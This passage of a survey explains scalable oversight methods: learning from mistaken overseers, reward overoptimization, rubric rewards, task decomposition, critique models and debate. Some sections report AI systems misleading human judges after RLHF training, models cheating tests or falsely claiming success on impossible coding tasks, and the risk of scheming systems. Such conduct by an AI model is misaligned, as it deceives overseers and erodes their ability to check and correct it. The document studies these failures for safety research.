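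Because the same values appear in both sums, developers can work them out from the feedback and then apply them to the true amounts. Suppose both code changes fix three bugs, Change 1 fails seven tests and Change 2 fails three. The overseer believes that Change 1 fails none. If a fixed bug is worth x and a failed test is worth z, the judged values of 9 and 6 mean that

3x + 0z = 9 and 3x + 3z = 6,

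so x = 3 and z = −1. The true value of Change 1 is then 3 × 3 − 7 = 2. The misleading judgment of 9 has become useful evidence about how much the overseer values a fixed bug.

This works only because the overseer saw some failed tests in Change 2. If every description left out failed tests, the feedback would be the same whether a failed test was worth −1, −10 or +10, and Change 1 could be worth 2, −61 or 79. Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean all the ways the outputs' true values could change without changing the feedback. They prove that there is no ambiguity if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features the overseer believed they saw across the observations. A few outputs that the overseer understands well could therefore help a great deal if they cover the features that matter.

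Lang and colleagues earlier tried a version of this on their two installation examples, with a simulated overseer whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training failed to find the best behaviour in any of four cases, while training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of these three successes to luck, because the feedback left some ambiguity. They also proved that without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

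In practice, developers would need to know both what the overseer believed and what the output really contains. They can sometimes learn what it contains by running the tests, but for a long report or an unreadable proof, finding this out is the problem they started with. Lang and Forré suggest that an approximate belief model could suffice if it can represent everything the exact one could, and that the internal representations of large AI models might supply one. The proposal is preliminary and the work is theoretical, so it is hard to say how well it would work with real overseers.

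### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an overseer's values, beliefs and mistakes cannot all be learned from the same answers without further assumptions. They use the word planner for whatever turns a person's values into actions, including the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any values, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the values.

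An overseer who picks Change 1 may want working code and have missed the failed tests, or may want descriptions that mention no failures and have made no mistake. They might also have no preference and be picking out of habit, or hate such descriptions and always pick what they hate most. Each explanation predicts the same answers, but they call for very different training. More observation doesn't help, since the proof holds even with complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation.

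When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both a person's values and the planner that turns them into actions. If the explanation is that people want exactly what they do, the program is hardly longer than a description of their behaviour, so no other explanation can be much shorter. A realistic account of human biases is probably longer. Reversing both the values and the planner produces the same behaviour and barely changes the program's length, so choosing the simplest explanation cannot even distinguish a person's values from their opposites. These arguments are partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

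Other researchers avoid the result by making more assumptions. Many assume that people choose well apart from random noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Some infer preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and others learn the planner from data, assuming it is close to noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the solution is to add assumptions. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot justify them, and add that people often agree on who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many such assumptions. They are less hopeful about explaining biases as the best use of limited brainpower, which they argue would be extremely difficult in practice and would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

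For overseers, the assumption could be quite mild. If someone changes their verdict after seeing the failed tests, developers can assume that the later verdict better reflects their values. The answers don't prove this, but few people would dispute it. The result therefore seems to hinder learning less when developers can inform overseers than when they can only watch behaviour.

### Training that raised approval without raising correctness

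*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on a stand-in for human judgment makes outputs harder for people to judge. It used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program.

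For the questions, the researchers trained with two reward models, a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena preferences and a task-specific one fitted to people's judgments of similar answers. For the programs, the reward was for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs that way. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

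| Training | Rise in approval | Share of wrong verdicts | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The judges also kept up their effort after training. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved, and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often.

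The main challenge to these results came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), who examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question task, the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples did not contain enough information to determine the answer, and the reward models were never given the passages. Training could therefore hardly reward the model for correct answers or teach it to find them. About a third of the programming problems also lost part of their text.

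Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text made a large difference. They did not repeat the human study. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

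Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic setup. That is true of some oversight, and a reward model that never sees the passage is a clear case of the partial observation that Lang and colleagues analysed. But developers who train on long documents would normally let the reward model read them. The experiment is good evidence that wrong answers can become more convincing when the reward cannot depend on whether they are right, though it probably overestimates how much ordinary training misleads people.

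### Pushing a learned score too far

Even if the overseer never makes a mistake, the reward model will, because it must generalise from a limited number of judgments. Training then favours outputs that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimization when it makes true quality fall while the learned score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human overseers and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained and validated smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimized a language model against the smaller models, the large model's score rose and then fell.

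They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which says how far the probabilities of the system's outputs have moved from their starting point. With d as its square root, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score can be modelled as d(α − βd). A larger α makes the gain rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it decline sooner. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to the best of about 150 outputs. The gain falls to 0.66 for the best of 60,000.

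More comparisons and larger reward models led to higher true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing.

If the learned score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing it would waste some effort on the noise, but the true score would never fall. Because the true score did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must take some other form. They may, for example, grow as the outputs become less like those in the training data.

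*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used as a proxy for true quality.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the gain in true score cannot exceed about

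σ√(2 · min(K, log(pM))),

where M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that developers allow, p the fraction of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ (here a number, not the logistic function) the spread of true scores. The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and provide no information about the rest, so a system can do no better than pick the best relevant output among those 2M. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average.

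The gain therefore grows very slowly with data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40% if every output is relevant. The formula also suggests increasing K in step with log(pM), since optimizing less leaves gains unused and optimizing more risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the overseer, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence accounted for 97–99% of the variation.

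In the experiments of both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues, the labels came from the true score, with at most random noise added. If an overseer instead systematically prefers Change 1, the worse change, more comparisons would bring the learned score closer to the judged values of 9 and 6. A rule that allows more optimization as the data grow would then push the system harder towards Change 1.

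## Splitting the judgment into criteria and subtasks

An overseer who cannot tell whether a long report is good may still be able to tell whether it answers the question, whether its figures match the sources and whether a client could follow it. Developers can ask the overseer about one quality of the whole output at a time, or break the task into pieces and ask about each piece. Both approaches need a rule for combining the answers into one score.

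### Adding up criteria

The simplest rule is a weighted sum,

U(y) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(y),

where uᵢ(y) measures how well output y does on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion.

In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out when a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria can represent a person's preferences. The main condition is that preferences on some criteria do not depend on the levels of the others. For example, an overseer who prefers an accurate but dull report to a lively one with a few errors when both are short must also prefer it when both are long. A weighted sum can reproduce the ranking if this condition holds for every group of criteria, at least three criteria matter, and the preferences are continuous. With only two criteria, the preferences must meet a further condition.

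Training on average reward requires a weighted sum that ranks individual outputs correctly and whose average also ranks lotteries over outputs correctly. The average does this only if the overseer cares just about how often outputs do well on each criterion, and not about which criteria they do well on together.

The preferences of an overseer who worries about convincing mistakes violate both conditions. This overseer prefers a true report to be clear and a false one to be unclear, because a clear falsehood misleads more people. Suppose the overseer's utilities are as follows.

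| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 6 |
| False | −6 | −2 |

A weighted sum adds the same amount for clarity whether a report is true or false. No weights fit the overseer's preferences, because that amount would have to be positive for true reports and negative for false ones. Weighted sums also fail on lotteries. Suppose one system writes clear truths half the time and unclear falsehoods the other half, while another writes unclear truths half the time and clear falsehoods the other half. Both systems' reports are true half the time and clear half the time, so every weighted sum gives them the same average, but the overseer's own averages are 4 for the first system and 0 for the second.

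Developers could easily miss this if most of their data consists of true reports. If 90% of the reports are true and half of each kind, true and false, are clear, the weighted sum with the smallest squared error adds 3.2 points for clarity (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4). Making a false report clearer then raises its reward by 3.2 but lowers its true value by 4.

Adding a term for the combination of truth and clarity solves the problem. With t = 1 for true reports and −1 for false ones, and c = 1 for clear reports and 0 for unclear ones, the formula 2 + 4t + 4tc gives all four utilities. Alternatively, the overseer could use different criteria, scoring how much true information and how much false information readers will take away, and those two scores could reasonably be added. Both methods require someone to know which reports are false.

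### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an output. An early relative is the compositional preference model, which Go, Korbak and colleagues proposed in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023). They had a language model rate responses on a list of qualities such as factuality, relevance and readability, then fitted the weights to people's comparisons:

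P(A over B) = σ(Σ wᵢ(uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum as the score. Go and colleagues reported that their models generalised better than ordinary reward models and were less prone to over-optimisation. People can also interpret the weights, unlike those of an ordinary reward model.

Go and colleagues used one list of qualities for every prompt in a dataset. More recent methods use a new rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Each rubric had 7.5 criteria on average.

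*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems that search the web and write long reports, used criteria written by people. One person wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them and asked for changes, and a third made final adjustments. The writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each prompt's field. The benchmark has 2,593 criteria for 101 prompts and took over 2,800 hours to produce, or about 28 hours per prompt. At that rate, rubrics for the 20,000 medical questions would take more than half a million hours.

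Criteria writers can also draw on experts' published work. ResearchQA, a benchmark described in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), takes many of its criteria from survey articles written by experts. It covers 21,400 questions in 75 fields.

A good rubric lets someone without medical training check a medical answer, because an expert has already listed the facts to look for. But this works only if somebody knows those facts in advance. Nobody can write a criterion that states the key step in solving an open problem in mathematics.

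Gunjal and colleagues found that much depends on the reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A model's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
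| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Without a rubric, giving the rating model a reference answer added nearly 8 points. A rubric written from the reference answer added another 4. The weakest rubric method scored only 0.3 points higher than rating against a reference, though Gunjal and colleagues describe it as significantly better.

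In the main experiments, rubrics gave relative improvements over plain ratings of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The same language model graded the answers during training and in the HealthBench test, so the test could not detect answers that exploit that model's mistakes. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing because those questions have known answers.

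### Who scores the criteria, and how the scores combine

Language models usually do the scoring. Sharma and colleagues checked three models' verdicts against those of nine people on 303 reports. They measured agreement by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.5 for random guesses between two equally common verdicts. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts, and fell to between 0.53 and 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added as a third option. Some fall was inevitable because a third option adds more ways to disagree.

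The wording of the criteria strongly affected agreement. Adding short examples raised yes-or-no agreement by one to three points. When a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement dropped to between 0.51 and 0.56, little better than guessing.

To combine the verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues tried a weighted share,

r = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. Sharma and colleagues use a similar formula, but also subtract points for errors. A weakness of such sums is that an answer can make up for a serious failure by doing well on everything else.

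One of the medical rubrics concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. With the weights used in training, the rubric has these points:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uses the formula correctly | 1.0 |
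| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 |
| Interprets a laboratory value | 0.3 |
| Warns of correcting too much | 0.9 |

A lenient grader could give 2.7 of the 5.3 points to an answer that does the arithmetic well but recommends all 780 mEq at once. Another answer gets 2.6 points because it recommends the safe dose, explains why that dose is partial and warns of the risk, but leaves out the calculation, the patient's data and the laboratory value.

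Gunjal and colleagues also showed the whole rubric to a model and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted share, perhaps because the model could treat some failures as decisive, but nobody can see exactly how it combined the criteria. Labelling criteria as essential, important or optional did not help in their tests, where the score was 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them.

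Longer reports tend to score higher under a rubric. For two of the three systems that Sharma and colleagues tested, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28. Longer reports may score higher because they contain more of the content the criteria cover, but training a system on the score would still encourage it to write more. The best system met 67.7% of the weighted criteria. Sharma and colleagues point out that a middling score could mean either a lack of polish or a dangerous gap.

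*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that training with rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with known answers has worked better than training with either alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Learning the combining rule from examples

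Peer reviewers often score a paper on several criteria and then give an overall score, so developers could use their scores to learn how people combine criteria. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. They prove that for some rules that satisfy this assumption, even the best weighted sum has an error of the same order as random guessing. The problem remains even if the sum can transform each criterion and include products of criteria.

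A weighted sum of raw scores can misrepresent an evaluator's preferences. If it ranks scores of 1 and 2 on two criteria above scores of 2 and 1, it must also rank 2 and 3 above 3 and 2. An evaluator who cares about the second criterion only until it reaches 2 would prefer 3 and 2. Kitch and Shah also show that a fitted sum can give more weight to the criterion evaluators care about less, if some combinations of scores are more common than others in the data.

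Their own method looks for the rule with the smallest value of

error on the data + λ × distance from a weighted sum.

With a very large λ, the result is a weighted sum. With λ = 0, it is the best-fitting rule that satisfies the assumption. λ is chosen by testing on a held-back quarter of the data. The method does nearly as well as linear regression if the true rule is a weighted sum, and it can learn any other rule that satisfies the assumption if it has enough data, which can be a lot. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d the number of criteria. Halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with three criteria and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

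In simulations where the overall score depended on the weakest criterion, linear regression had about 1.2 times the error of the new method with 50 examples and over 13 times with 1,000. On hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, the new method removed up to 69% of the avoidable error, but the gain was small compared with the noise in the ratings. Kitch and Shah also analysed reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Using a simplified model of how the conference makes decisions, they estimate that nearly 16% of decisions would change if all reviewers combined their criteria in the same way.

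The overseer who wants false reports to be unclear violates their assumption. Given equal numbers of the four reports in the earlier example, the method with λ = 0 would score both false reports at −4. Training would no longer reward clarity in false reports, but it would not discourage it either.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to combine the scores of ten language-model judges, each with a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. Another language model played 14 types of people, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Each of 2,000 answers to general questions got an overall score from one of these simulated people, chosen at random. The table gives the share of the variation in those scores that each method explained.

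| Method | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35.3% |
| Average of ten judges, rescaled | 49.8% |
| Sum of learned curves, one per judge | 57.5% |
| Small neural network | 57.8% |

Unlike the sum of curves, the neural network could represent interactions between the judges, such as between truth and clarity. The nearly equal results suggest that these interactions mattered little here, but that may not hold for real overseers, because no human scored the answers. When the target was the average score of all 14 simulated people, the sum of curves explained 69.5% of the variation, so disagreement among them accounted for much of the unexplained variation.

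The learned rules still performed well when Sprejer and colleagues made the judges systematically harsh or generous, while the plain average lost up to 40% of its performance. The rules were less robust to distorted training scores. When half of the simulated people gave biased scores or avoided the ends of the scale, the rules explained less than 40% of the variance.

The harmlessness judge was among the least important in Sprejer and colleagues' analysis. They measured importance by how confidently they could detect a judge's effect, which is different from how much people care about harm. If few of the answers were harmful, the data would provide little evidence of how much people care.

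### Getting help with the parts

A rubric still asks someone to judge the whole output, one quality at a time. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) suggested training AI systems to help with this in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*. Their method, recursive reward modelling, goes as follows:

1. People judge outputs on tasks they can evaluate unaided, and developers use a reward model fitted to those judgments to train a system.
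2. People use this system to help them judge outputs on a harder task.
3. Developers fit a new reward model to the assisted judgments and train a system for the harder task.
4. That system helps with judgments on a still harder task, and so on.

An overseer judging a novel, for example, might use one helper to summarise the plot, another to check the grammar and a third to look for contradictions. The method assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing it, and that people can judge the helpers' work well enough to train them.

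*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, which breaks up questions instead. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can answer harder questions with copies of the improved model.

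If every question splits into three, an answer after five rounds can draw on 3⁵ = 243 of the smallest questions, although nobody works through all of them. Errors can also add up. If each of these questions has an independent 1% chance of a wrong answer, and any wrong answer spoils the result, the final answer would be right only about 9% of the time. Many tasks can tolerate some wrong answers, particularly if the person can spot inconsistent ones. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program in place of the person.

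### Summarizing books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) broke book summarization into smaller tasks that people could oversee. They split each book into passages and trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize them. The model then summarized groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts. They needed to read only the text the model was summarizing at that step, so they could supervise the work without reading the book.

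To test the results, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Roughly 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, about the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% got a 5. Many of its summaries read more like lists of events than connected accounts.

Some of this probably comes from splitting the book. A remark in chapter two may turn out to explain the ending, but someone who sees only chapter two has no reason to keep it in the summary, and later steps cannot recover it. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the experiment is now more useful as evidence about supervision than about summarizing. It showed that people can train a system on a long task by judging short pieces, but that judging every piece well does not guarantee a good overall result.

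### Judging short stretches of a long task

*A Theoretical Case-Study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) is a mathematical study of judging outputs in pieces. In its setting, a high-level policy sets goals, a low-level policy carries them out, and people can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size.

Yan and Lipton show how to train the whole system using people's numerical scores for short stretches of behaviour. With this method, the system's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero over time. If people can only say which of two stretches is better, the system also needs comparisons between high-level plans.

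As with the medical answer and the poem, comparisons within each part cannot settle trade-offs between the parts, such as whether to spend an hour on research or on writing.

### Experts who can only rule out answers

Some problems do not split into steps because they require knowledge of several fields at once. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial knowledge to estimate how often an AI system is right.

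Every question has K possible answers, each belonging to one expert's field. For each question, the researchers pick an expert at random and ask whether the correct answer is in that expert's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one answer. Let q be the share of questions with a "no" in which the AI did not choose the ruled-out answer.

If the AI is right, it never chooses that option. If it is wrong, it does so with probability 1/(K − 1), because the expert was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers. With A as the AI's accuracy,

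q = 1 − (1 − A)/(K − 1), so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Ruling out an answer provides less information than identifying the right one. Matching the precision of one correct answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A answers of "no", where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is about 4 in this example, but 71 for an AI with 20% accuracy and 16 options. A set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries was roughly like the second case. On the original small set, the accuracy estimate was 11% from rejections alone and 19% from correct answers, with standard errors of about 16 and 7 points.

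Combining both kinds of answer worked better. On a set of medical abstracts, the combined estimate was 69.7%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide automatic searches for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting designs beat several hand-designed ones. They tried two versions of the score in each search and reported the better one, so these results may be somewhat inflated.

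The researchers generated every "yes" and "no" from known answers instead of asking experts, so the tests leave out experts' mistakes. If experts wrongly rejected 10% of the answers that belong to their field, the estimate for the AI with 70% accuracy and four options would fall to about 64%. The method also needs a list of options that match experts' fields, which a long report rarely comes with. Finding a bug may suit the method better, because an engineer may be able to say that the bug is not in the payment system.

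### When the parts are hard to judge and the errors are shared

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute question whether splitting a task makes it easy enough to judge. They examine plans to have AI agents research how to make later AI systems safe. The final output would be an estimate of the chance that the next system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal.

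Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. For others, human judgment is systematically wrong. Splitting a safety assessment can leave subtasks that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. Splitting still helps if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

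The judgments of the parts also have to be combined correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a system is not scheming. If all ten depend on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before reading the papers, and there is a 20% chance that the theory they share is wrong. A system that is not scheming always gets a reassuring result. A scheming system always gets a reassuring result if the theory is wrong, and gets one in each paper with an independent 50% chance if the theory is right. The chance that a scheming system gets a reassuring result in any single paper is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%. After ten reassuring papers, the chance of scheming is about 0.6% if the papers are treated as independent, but about 17% once the shared theory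 is taken into account. Assuming independence makes the overall assessment far too confident, even if every paper is accurate about its own experiment.

Rubrics can have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues use about 26 criteria per prompt, and if one model grades them all, its errors probably share causes. If the criteria have equal weights and the errors on any two have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 26 verdicts reduces the error only as much as averaging about four independent ones.

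Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more shared errors than human research, because the agents may have the same weights, training data and reward model. They also expect some mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the system that it is being tested.

Their paper argues its case without testing any method of splitting tasks, but it cites signs that current systems misreport difficult work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases.

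Showing people only the most important papers would leave fewer shared errors to account for, but people would then have to trust the agent that chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts cannot. Non-experts would judge the parts with help from AI, and researchers would compare the conclusion from those combined judgments with the experts' answer.

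## Critiques and debate as help for the overseer

Training that rewards a system for writing convincing reports gives it no incentive to point out their faults. Developers can reward a second system for finding those faults, and give the overseer its list to use when judging the report.

### Critique models

A critique model reads an output and lists possible faults. The overseer checks each one and then judges the output. This helps if checking a reported fault is easier than finding it, as is often true of code. A bug that takes a day to find may take a minute to confirm once the overseer knows which line to check.

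The best-known early tests come from OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. But even the largest models seemed to detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques.

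In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. People put bugs into ChatGPT's code and described them, so the developers knew what the critic ought to find. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. A person working with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

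These results concern the critiques themselves, not whether they improve an overseer's verdicts. Leike (2024) described a direct test of this in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about work he had led at OpenAI. People had to say whether a program was correct without running it, either alone or with a critic's help. The critic's help raised their accuracy on average, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a critic built on a stronger model would show a clearer effect.

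False alarms may be part of the reason. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug, and a critic reports a bug in 90 of those but also in 180 of the 900 sound ones. Only a third of its reports are correct. An overseer who trusts every report will reject 180 sound programs, and one who tires of false alarms will start to dismiss real bugs. The critic still helps the overseer identify sound programs, since only 10 of the 730 it doesn't flag have a serious bug.

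Developers can also train a system to write outputs that are easier to check. In another experiment that Leike described, an honest model tried to solve school maths problems and convince a small checking model that its solutions were right. A "sneaky" model tried to convince the checker of wrong solutions, and the checker learned to tell right from wrong. As this training went on, people given 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions faster and more accurately. When the team rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became less accurate. However, the model trained to write readable solutions solved considerably fewer problems than it could have.

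Neither the critic nor the sneaky model has to face a reply. A critic can persuade the overseer with a complaint that sounds serious but isn't, unless someone has a reason to answer it.

### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate in 2018. Two systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing. The overseer reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, as the researchers hoped, both systems should learn to make true and useful statements.

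OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob says Bali is better, which sounds plausible because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The user can check how long a passport takes, though they cannot check whether Alaska is the best place to go.

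Suppose the debaters dispute the total of 1,024 invoices, and Alice's figure is too high. She has to give separate totals for the first 512 and the last 512. These must add up to her figure, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong total, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single invoice, which the overseer looks up. If Alice's figure had been right, Bob's objections would have led to an invoice that she had reported correctly. In amplification, the answer depends on all the small questions, but in debate the overseer checks only one path through them.

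In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to name a handwritten digit from six pixels of the picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels, one honestly and one in support of a wrong digit, it was right 88.9% of the time.

### What the complexity result claims

In the mathematical version of debate, the judge is a program whose running time may grow only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. If one adviser gives the judge a solution to check, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, such as whether a large Sudoku grid can be completed. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took.

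A board game with a limited number of moves shows where the extra power comes from. A full proof that the first player can force a win would have to cover every possible reply, because the opponent in any single winning game might have had a better one. Such a proof could be astronomically long. In a debate, the opponent plays the best reply, and the judge has only one game to look at. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

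The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which could take them an impossibly long time, and that the judge makes no mistakes about the last small point. It describes the best strategies but does not show that training would find them. A program cannot always replace the overseer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a human has to do the verifying.

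### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could find the wrong half of the invoices because he knew what was in them. Suppose Alice instead presents a technical argument with 1,000 necessary steps, one of which is false. Bob has good reasons to reject the conclusion but cannot tell which step fails, and Alice may not know either. If he picks a step at random, then 999 times out of 1,000 the overseer will find it sound and Alice will win. Beth Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after trying debates between people.

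The original theorem avoids the problem by allowing the honest debater unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which the honest debater needs only a moderate amount. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a dishonest debater gains no advantage even from exponentially more computation. The rules work for questions that a long but manageable procedure could settle, including a procedure that relies on human judgments. The honest debater carries out the procedure and can see where the opponent departs from it. This doesn't help Bob if he rejects the conclusion for some other reason, such as a feel for the subject that he can't put into words.

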